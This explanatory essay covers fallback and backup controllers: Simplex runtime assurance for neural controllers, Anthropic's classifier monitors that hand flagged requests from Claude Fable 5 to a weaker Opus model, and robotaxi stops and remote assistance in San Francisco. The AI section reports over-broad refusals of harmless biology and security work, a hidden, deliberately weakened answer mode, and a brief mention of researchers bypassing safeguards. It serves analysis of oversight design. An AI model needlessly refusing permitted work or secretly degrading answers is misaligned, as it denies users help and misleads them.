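In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) tested an automatic backup for neural controllers by simulating 15 F-16s that had to cross a circle without coming within 1,500 feet of one another. When neural networks flew the aircraft directly, two of them collided. With the backup system in place, all 15 crossed safely, following a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

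Their system removes one of the hardest requirements of Simplex, which is to verify the backup in advance for every situation it might face. It checks one plan at a time instead:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, writes a plan that starts with this command and ends in something the aircraft can safely do forever, such as circling.
3. A checking program simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the plan in storage.
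4. The aircraft carries out the next command from the stored plan.

For the car in the earlier example, each plan might be to follow the main controller for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop.

If a new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the aircraft keeps following the old plan. The stored plan is always safe from the current position, because it is safe at the start and the checking program replaces it only with another safe plan. Both controllers can therefore fail completely without causing a collision, provided the checking program is correct and its model is accurate. This method requires more computation during the flight, because the program has to simulate a complete plan at every step.

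A checking program that rejected every new plan would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result, which they call transparency. The main controller keeps full control provided that its commands always leave a safe plan available, that the second controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and that the checking program never rejects a safe plan. Real controllers won't meet these conditions exactly, so some needless interventions are likely.

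### A delivery robot on a pavement

A more recent experiment shows how much a backup controller can reduce performance. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) studied a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path because the pavement was about 2 metres wide. The main controller was a neural network. The backup was a simple rule that steered towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead, at no more than half the robot's top speed.

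To find the recoverable region, the researchers ran the backup in nearly 1.2 million short simulations, starting from different distances and angles to the path. Within the region they chose, the backup never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 0.05 metres between checks, so they subtracted that distance and set the switch to hand over control once the backup's predicted deviation exceeded 0.631 metres.

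They also made a deliberately bad main controller by ending its training early. These are the results from 30 simulated runs of each version on a track with sharp corners:

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly trained, no backup | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Badly trained, with backup | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained, no backup | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained, with backup | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
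| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

With the backup available, the robot never broke the 1-metre limit, whichever neural network was driving. But with both networks it strayed further than the 0.681 metres predicted in simulation. Jäger and colleagues explain that the sharp corners created situations their simulations hadn't covered. The calculated bound was too low, and the robot stayed within the limit because there was some slack left.

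There was also little reason to use the neural network on this track, because the backup alone stayed closer to the path and was almost as fast. The fully trained network did better on a gently curving track, where it averaged 0.543 metres per second with the backup on standby, compared with 0.498 for the backup alone. The system apparently never switched to the backup there. A Simplex system outperforms its backup only if the main controller is good enough to stay in control much of the time. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot but describe those field tests as preliminary.

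### When to hand control back

Part of the robot's lost speed came from the rule for returning control. Once the backup took over, it kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time it had needed in the simulations to settle back onto the path.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in traditional Simplex never gives control back. This is safe, but one bad command ends the mission.

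The opposite extreme is to hand control back as soon as the main controller's next command would be safe. This preserves the invariant, but control can flip back and forth. Suppose the car above is 42.5 metres from the obstacle when the backup starts braking. After half a second it is travelling at 17.5 metres per second with 33.1 metres to go, which is just enough distance to return control to the main controller. If the main controller accelerates, the backup has to take over again 0.1 seconds later. The passengers would feel the car alternate between hard braking and acceleration all the way to the obstacle.

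Phan and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. The switch can simulate the main controller for some time ahead and return control only if the backup wouldn't have to take over again during that period. Or it can wait until the system is well away from the point where the backup would take over. Both rules are stricter than safety requires. Jäger and colleagues' minimum time is a cruder way to do the same thing, and it can keep the backup in control long after the danger has passed.

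Auto GCAS returns control quickly, which makes sense when the main controller is a person who was briefly distracted. On the F-35, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes over, steers the aircraft out of danger and returns control to the pilot, as Military & Aerospace Electronics describes.

Returning control to the main controller doesn't achieve much if it makes the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the neural network while the backup is in charge. The network continues to propose commands, which the system simulates but doesn't carry out. Training penalizes the unsafe ones.

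The choice of training examples strongly affects whether a network learns to avoid unsafe commands. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole, with a backup controller ready to step in. In one version, they replaced each unsafe command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, they trained the network on its own unsafe command, with a penalty attached. When tested from the same 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on replacements produced an unsafe command in every test, while the penalised networks never did. The result was the same with two different learning methods. A backup that corrects every mistake during training can apparently leave the network dependent on it.

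### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the main controller's command completely, even if a small change would have made it safe. A minimal-change filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the main controller's. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering and treat it as the main alternative to Simplex.

In the car example, let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres and a the acceleration, with negative values for braking. The filter chooses the value of a closest to the requested one that still leaves room to stop after the next check:

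20 × 0.1 + ½ × a × 0.1² + (20 + 0.1a)² / (2 × 5) ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the third is its braking distance after that. If the main controller requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the two methods give these results at 20 metres per second:

| Distance to obstacle | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Accelerate at 2 | Accelerate at 2 |
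| 42.5 m | Brake at 5 | Accelerate at 1.2 |
| 41 m | Brake at 5 | Brake at 2.5 |
| 40 m | Brake at 5 | Brake at 5 |

The filter gives a smoother ride, and it largely avoids the question of when to hand control back, because the main controller always has as much influence as safety allows. It can also handle more situations. If a car is too close to an obstacle to stop, a backup that only brakes cannot avoid a collision, but a filter that considers both steering and braking may find a way around the obstacle.

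However, a filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every check, and it needs a model of how each possible command would change the car's motion. It also lets an aggressive main controller drive the car to the edge of the recoverable region and keep it there. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the car then has no margin. A backup that takes over and keeps control for a while moves the car away from the edge.

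Whether a filter should adjust the main controller's command or a backup should take over completely depends partly on how the main controller fails. If a neural network is usually right but sometimes accelerates slightly too hard, its command is a good starting point and a filter can reduce the acceleration. If a pilot has passed out with a hand on the stick, there is no sensible command to preserve, so a complete takeover is better.

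## Passing a request to a less capable model: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, uses a handover for text requests that is much like the Simplex switch. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, with software that checks requests for dangerous subjects. When the software flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

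The alarm is there because Anthropic worries that a correct answer from Fable would help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, not because the answer is likely to be wrong. The second model therefore has to be worse than the first, at least at the dangerous parts of the task. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with some of the checks removed, as Claude Mythos 5, but only to organisations it has vetted.

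The monitors are classifiers, smaller AI systems separate from Fable. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. They check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A document the user hasn't opened can therefore trigger a classifier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check for a later model, Opus 5, in which a probe screens every request and a second model evaluates only those the probe flags.

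Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable with its safeguards on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, as intended. But this design works only while the fallback model is too weak to be dangerous itself. Opus 5.5 is now capable enough in biology to need classifiers like Fable's, and its flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic therefore has to keep older models running to handle newer models' flagged requests.

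### A block before the answer starts

Suppose a company's program asks Fable to explain how a piece of malware works, and a classifier flags the request before Fable has written anything. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API (the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude) by default returns an empty answer, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and a category, in this case "cyber". The API treats this as a successful response, not an error, so a program that checks only for errors could show its user a blank screen.

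If the developer has turned on the fallback, Anthropic's servers run the same request on Opus and return a single response. The response identifies Opus as the model that answered and opens with a marker recording the handover. A usage record lists both attempts. The user waits longer for the first word because Opus starts only after the classifier has blocked Fable.

Developers have to switch on the fallback in every request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave it out. The fallback is probably optional because a company may have tested its product with one model and not want another to answer instead. A developer can accept Anthropic's recommended substitute or name up to three models. If the substitute is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal,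 so the fallback is least dependable when traffic is heavy.

People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to set anything up. The apps switch to Opus automatically.

In June, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output. By September, it was charging for them when the request involved biology, AI development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. The charge was meant to discourage large-scale attacks on its safeguards, and Anthropic chose these categories because it measured few false alarms in them. But a biologist whose harmless request is refused now pays for Fable to process it and for Opus to answer it.

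### A block in the middle of an answer

Suppose a developer asks Fable to review some login code. Fable writes three paragraphs, and a classifier flags the fourth when it begins to describe an attack. If the program streams the answer, showing each word as the model writes it, the developer has already read the first three paragraphs and the software can't take them back.

The API keeps the partial answer, adds a marker, and has Opus continue from where Fable stopped. Opus receives Fable's text but not its private reasoning or any incomplete tool call, so it may have to guess how Fable would have continued. The response starts with a label naming Fable, so a program that reads only that label will attribute the whole answer to Fable.

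Without streaming, the developer has not yet received any of Fable's answer, so the API drops the partial text and Opus starts afresh. This avoids mixing two models' work in one reply, but the customer still pays for the text Fable wrote.

Answers that involve tools are harder to hand over. According to the June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if Fable had already searched the web or run code on Anthropic's servers during the request, the API returned a refusal instead of passing the request to Opus. The developer could then continue from the partial response without losing the finished work.

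### Why later turns stay with Opus

After the apps switch to Opus, it stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The user can go back to Fable at any time, but the flagged message is still in the conversation and may be flagged again. Bricken and colleagues say this is why resending the same request to Fable only produces another refusal. A Simplex switch that returns control too early has a similar problem.

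For about an hour after a switch, the API sends later turns straight to the substitute model, so the customer doesn't pay for an attempt that a classifier would predictably block. When several agents work on a task together, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to Opus.

A single false alarm can therefore affect many answers. In a 40-message conversation, a false alarm on the fifth message means that Opus answers 36 of them unless the user switches back.

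### Which requests go where

The route depends on the subject and on the model the user chose. This table combines the launch rules with Anthropic's later help pages, including Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| Subject | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 and 5.1 by September | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
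| High-risk biology | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | No switch | Opus 5 |
| Building frontier AI models | Hidden limit, then Opus 4.8 | An Opus model | No switch | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 | Depends on the product | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 5 won't help with every biology request, even though it doesn't switch to a less capable model. Anthropic has long used narrower classifiers to block requests related to biological weapons, and Opus 5 has safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8.

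Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning without offering a substitute model, presumably because Anthropic doesn't want to give away a weaker model's reasoning either. Fable's help page for app users lists distillation among the subjects that trigger a switch to Opus. However, the API documentation recommends no substitute model for requests to reproduce Fable's reasoning, so in its default mode the API refuses these requests without passing them to another model.

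Fable 5.2 keeps the same general design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most apps still send the model's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, and API customers still have to configure the fallback themselves.

### How often it happened

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure came from early data and doesn't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The rate also varied widely between users. Someone who used Fable for spreadsheets might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly, because Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked.

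Anthropic explained that decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Harmful work is also often hard to tell from useful work. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company therefore set the classifiers to flag even requests that were very likely harmless.

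In its August post, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the rules for which biology is off limits, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Anthropic updated its own apps and API platform before the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

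The updated classifier triggered 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the test. If the update only removed alarms, at least 85% of the original fallbacks were false alarms by Anthropic's later standard, because they involved requests the company now allows Fable to answer.

False alarms in cybersecurity increased before they declined. The US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos on 12 June, after a report that researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models. Fable returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

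Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Those safeguards probably included the stricter July classifier, so the reduction since launch may be smaller. Part of the reduction came from a change in Anthropic's rules, which now allow Fable to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them.

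Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the 85% and 60% reductions together in September, although the biology update was almost a month old by then. Anthropic had also narrowed its description of the 85% reduction, from all biology-related fallbacks in August to only those on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. The two measures would be the same only if almost all the fallbacks in the August test came from such harmless requests.

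### Complaints about false alarms

Anthropic had expected complaints about the safeguards. On launch day Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate science and security work would go to Opus. Anthropic later acknowledged that many users found them too broad. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards.

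Anthropic responded mainly with the August and September updates. It also runs verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for access with fewer restrictions. These programmes address a weakness that a better classifier can't fully fix. The same question about a virus may be routine from a vaccine laboratory and alarming from someone else, and the text alone may not show which it is.

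### What users could see

Since launch, app users have been able to tell which model answered. Anthropic promised in the announcement to inform them of every switch, and the help page describes a notice and a label on the response.

In other products, it was less clear whether the reader would learn of a switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer's text. For streamed API answers blocked before the first word, Bricken and colleagues called the retry "invisible" and wrote that no event marked it, but the June API documentation described a marker at the start. In both accounts, later turns that go straight to Opus carry no marker, because no classifier blocked anything on those turns. In all these cases a developer could check the usage record, but the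 reader would know about the switch only if the developer's program showed it.

Fable also had a separate, hidden limit on AI research. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card as saying that safeguards on building frontier AI models "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it ran, or giving it a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

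That is about three requests in 10,000, but no AI researcher could tell whether theirs was one. A researcher who got a poor answer might have abandoned a good idea, or published a comparison that made Fable look weaker than it was. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, calling the practice "shockingly hostile". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters, however frustrating, but called the hidden limit the damaging part.

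Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). According to the system card's change log for 11 June, flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to an Opus model, as in the other categories, and users would see the switch.

Anthropic defended its original choice in a statement that frb copied to a news forum in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be more robust, which takes time, while hidden ones could be narrower and catch very few harmless requests. This argument has some merit, and the company warned Fortune that users might now see more false alarms. But users who see a false alarm can complain or use another model, which they can't do if they don't know their answer was weakened. By September Anthropic listed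 AI development among the categories with the fewest false alarms, so it seems to have made the safeguards both visible and reasonably precise within three months.

### What fallbacks did to benchmarks

Benchmarks are meant to measure one model. When Opus answers some of the questions given to Claude Fable 5, the score reflects both models, and testers have to choose how to count Opus's answers.

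*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, published Fable's results with Opus answering the questions Fable refused and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with Opus's help, ranking second, and 55.56% without it, ranking 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%, because few of the tasks involved a flagged subject.

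Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Opus took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. It counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score of 64.9, which ranked first. The score fairly reflects what a customer with the fallback switched on would get, but it probably understates what the underlying model can do.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks carried out by software agents, separated the tasks that Fable had finished alone from those that Opus had taken over:

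| System | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it finished alone | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, combined | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% |

The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. If all of these had switched to Opus, the combined score should have been about 21.0%, so the two counts probably cover different sets of tasks. Comparing the first two rows directly is also risky, because the tasks that set off alarms may have been harder or easier than the rest.

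Anthropic's own comparisons have the same problem. It reported scores of 17.1% for Fable 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. But Fable 5 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened, while an Opus model finished such tasks for Fable 5.1, so some of the apparent improvement comes from the scoring.

Comparing Fable with Mythos is a better way to measure the effect of the safeguards, since they are the same model with different restrictions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The gap of about five points is a reasonable estimate of how much the safeguards lowered Fable's score, although some of it could be chance. Outside testers couldn't make this comparison at launch because Mythos 5 wasn't public.

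Testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now lets users name the substitute models in advance and records the details of any refusal. A score is much easier to interpret if the tester also publishes the share of tasks that the substitute answered.

### Refusing, substituting or pausing

The apps also offer a third response. A user can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The user can edit the message and try Fable again, or send it to a less capable model. The three responses have different effects depending on the request:

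| Response | Harmless question in a chat | Harmless step in an agent's overnight job | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | The job may stop | No help |
| Substitute | An immediate answer from Opus | Opus carries on | Whatever help Opus would give |
| Pause | The user chooses what to do | The job waits until morning | The user can still try Opus |

The GPQA results show how much substitution can help when an alarm is false. The gap between the two scores means that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after they were refused. With refusal alone, a user would have received no answer to those questions.

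A less obvious drawback of substitution is that it makes false alarms easier for a company to tolerate. Anthropic justified its broad classifiers partly by arguing that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. That is true of each request, but substitution also allowed the company to launch with almost all of biology flagged, which would have been much harder to defend if every flagged request had been refused.

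Refusal is better when a weaker answer could do more harm than no answer. A company that has tested Fable for checking contracts may want to queue a flagged contract for a lawyer rather than let a model it hasn't tested approve it. Testers who want to benchmark Fable alone also need to see the refusals.

Pausing suits someone who is watching the conversation and cares which model answers. A programmer halfway through a difficult change might want to remove an irrelevant file that triggered the safeguard before Opus takes over the rest. For everyday questions, pausing is probably not worth the interruption, and substituting the other model with a clear label is a sensible default.

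## Stopping and calling for help: robotaxis in San Francisco

Robotaxis are taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When the software can't safely continue, the car usually stops, asks a person for help, or does both. Unlike a paused chat, a stopped car gets in other people's way because it takes up a lane. San Francisco's experience shows how each response can fail.

### The minimal risk condition

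A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it can't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that also sorts automated driving into levels. At level 3, the software drives but a person has to take over when prompted. At level 4, the software must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help.

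Under this definition, a car with a failing sensor might stop in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder or creep to the next side street, and these stops differ greatly in risk. Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the concept. He would classify a car by what it does while it waits for remote help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is level 4. If it simply pauses in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't, it is arguably level 3, because it depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

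A verified backup controller ends in a state that engineers have checked in advance, but nobody can check every place where a robotaxi might stop. The risk also depends on the time of day, since a stop that is harmless at midnight can block an ambulance at noon.

### Remote assistance

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, employs remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars. The assistant signals the safest action but doesn't take control of the car, which then typically proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). For example, a car behind a stationary lorry might request guidance on whether to wait or go round. The assistant looks at the camera images and responds, and the car's software steers.

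Answering questions from a car is less demanding than driving it remotely. At 30 mph a car covers nearly 7 metres in half a second, so a remote driver whose video lags by that much could easily hit something. An answer about a parked lorry is still correct half a second later. One assistant can also serve many cars, because most cars need no help most of the time.

Waymo disclosed in March 2026 that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*). The Voice of San Francisco reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles in December 2025, so there was roughly one assistant for every 36 cars. If each assistant handles one car at a time, there are enough assistants as long as fewer than 3% of the cars need help at once.

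Some problems need a person at the car. When a passenger falls asleep and doesn't respond to the loudspeaker, company protocols often require the assistant to call 911. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that Austin, Texas, recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a hospital trip.

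The assistant may still be right to make each call, since a wrong guess could be fatal. But Waymo pays very little when a call sends a city ambulance to a sleeping passenger, so it has less reason than the city to reduce false alarms. The company told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

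### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

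Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, traced the second movement to a classification error. The software detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, and it did not recognise that a person was under the car. The car's default response to a side impact was to move out of traffic.

That default makes sense in most crashes. A car that stays in its lane after a minor bump may cause another collision, and its passengers may have to get out in moving traffic. Here, however, the software chose the response for a crash that hadn't happened. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software similarly acted on a wrong description of the pedestrian.

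An invented example shows how much certainty the default needs. Suppose staying in the lane causes an average loss of 1, from the chance of a second collision. Pulling over causes no loss if the road under the car is clear, and a loss of 1,000 if somebody is there. Pulling over is then better only if the chance of a person underneath is below one in 1,000. A classifier that is right 99% of the time isn't accurate enough to decide this alone after a collision with a pedestrian, although it might be after a scrape with a parked van.

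Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. By then California had withdrawn the company's permit, partly because regulators believed Cruise had not been open with them about the dragging. The company eventually stopped operating, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble by staying stopped. On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer.

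Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It says the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed replies and contributed to congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

The timeline below draws on three sources. Waymo (2026) is the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) includes the mayor's text messages.

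| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Traffic lights start to fail, without much effect on Waymo's cars |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way, which delays it by 40 minutes |
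| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo because one of its cars is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same car |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

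The requests surged around sunset. Waymo attributes the surge to the scale of the outage and its system's cautious approach to fully dark signals, though darkness may also have made the unlit junctions harder for the software to assess.

CBS News offers a different explanation, that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed. Some may have, but Waymo's assistants received more requests than they could handle, which suggests that many cars could still connect. The company's filing also doesn't blame lost coverage.

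### Checking the numbers

During the blackout, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand, according to news reports. At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it voluntarily disclosed the number of stops.

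Waymo's filing confirms both figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others retrieved the car in the rest, at most 63 cases. The county transportation authority's summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026 gives the number as at least 63. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it must mean stops, since there were only 829 cars.

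The count of 1,593 stops is too high as a measure of the problem with dark signals, because it includes cars caught in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another vehicle. Some of the 63 retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. But the count also leaves out how long each car was stopped, so a 40-minute stop counts the same as a two-minute one. At the hearing, the city's supervisors (its legislators) asked how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, and Waymo declined to answer.

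SFMTA found 42 separate reports about driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks it missed many incidents because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also says it can't easily distinguish the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city's records show at least four.

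### How the queue grew

Remote assistance can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 50 assistants each answer one request a minute. At 45 requests a minute, they keep up, and a new request waits a few seconds. If demand rises by two-thirds, to 75 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 25 a minute. After 20 minutes, 500 requests are waiting, and a new one waits ten minutes for an answer.

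The backlog also outlasts the surge. If demand falls back to 45 a minute, the assistants have only five answers a minute to spare, and they need 100 minutes to clear the 500 requests. The table compares some other options:

| After the first 20 minutes | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand stays high, 25 assistants join | 75 | 75 | Never |
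| Demand returns to normal | 45 | 50 | 100 minutes |
| Demand returns to normal, 10 assistants join | 45 | 60 | 33 minutes |
| Most cars no longer need to ask | 25 | 50 | 20 minutes |

A real backlog can't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send more requests. But each request in the queue comes from a stopped car, so the growth slows only as more of the fleet stops.

Stopped cars can also create new requests. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell a car it can go while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer. Smith suspects that the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

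The underlying weakness is that Waymo's staffing relied on cars needing help at different times. On a normal day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a street party. In the blackout, hundreds of cars needed help with nearly the same problem at once. Employing enough assistants for such a day would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year. It would be better for one person to decide how the whole fleet should treat dark traffic signals in that part of the city.

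The software could also take the length of the queue into account. Escalation works less well when the wait is long, so the car could then request help only at the junctions where it is least certain, and look for somewhere to pull over before it gets stuck.

### The other queue

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, 911 operators received about 40% more calls than usual, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars.

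SFMTA describes a smaller failure during an emergency on 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. The company therefore had a warning that its hotline couldn't cope with emergencies.

Firefighters' procedure for a driverless car in their way is to try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it for a firefighter to drive. Each step takes someone away from the fire. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told supervisors that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

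### When to stop a fleet

Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the requests surged. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the company should have stopped sooner and called the episode a failure of operational management.

A suspension prevents new trips, but cars with passengers still have to drop them off and then drive to a depot or find somewhere to park, possibly through more dark junctions. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the supervisors that the company had not cancelled trips straight away because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. The cars still on the road help explain why most of the city's reports came after the suspension.

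A fleet-wide stop therefore works only if it begins before the situation looks desperate. At 3 pm, Waymo's cars were mostly handling the blackout, and stopping the service would have stranded customers when the blackout had also disrupted trains. The power company's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return made waiting look more reasonable than it was. Even so, an hour of rapidly growing delays was a clear enough signal to stop, and Waymo apparently had no automatic alarm for it.

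### What Waymo changed

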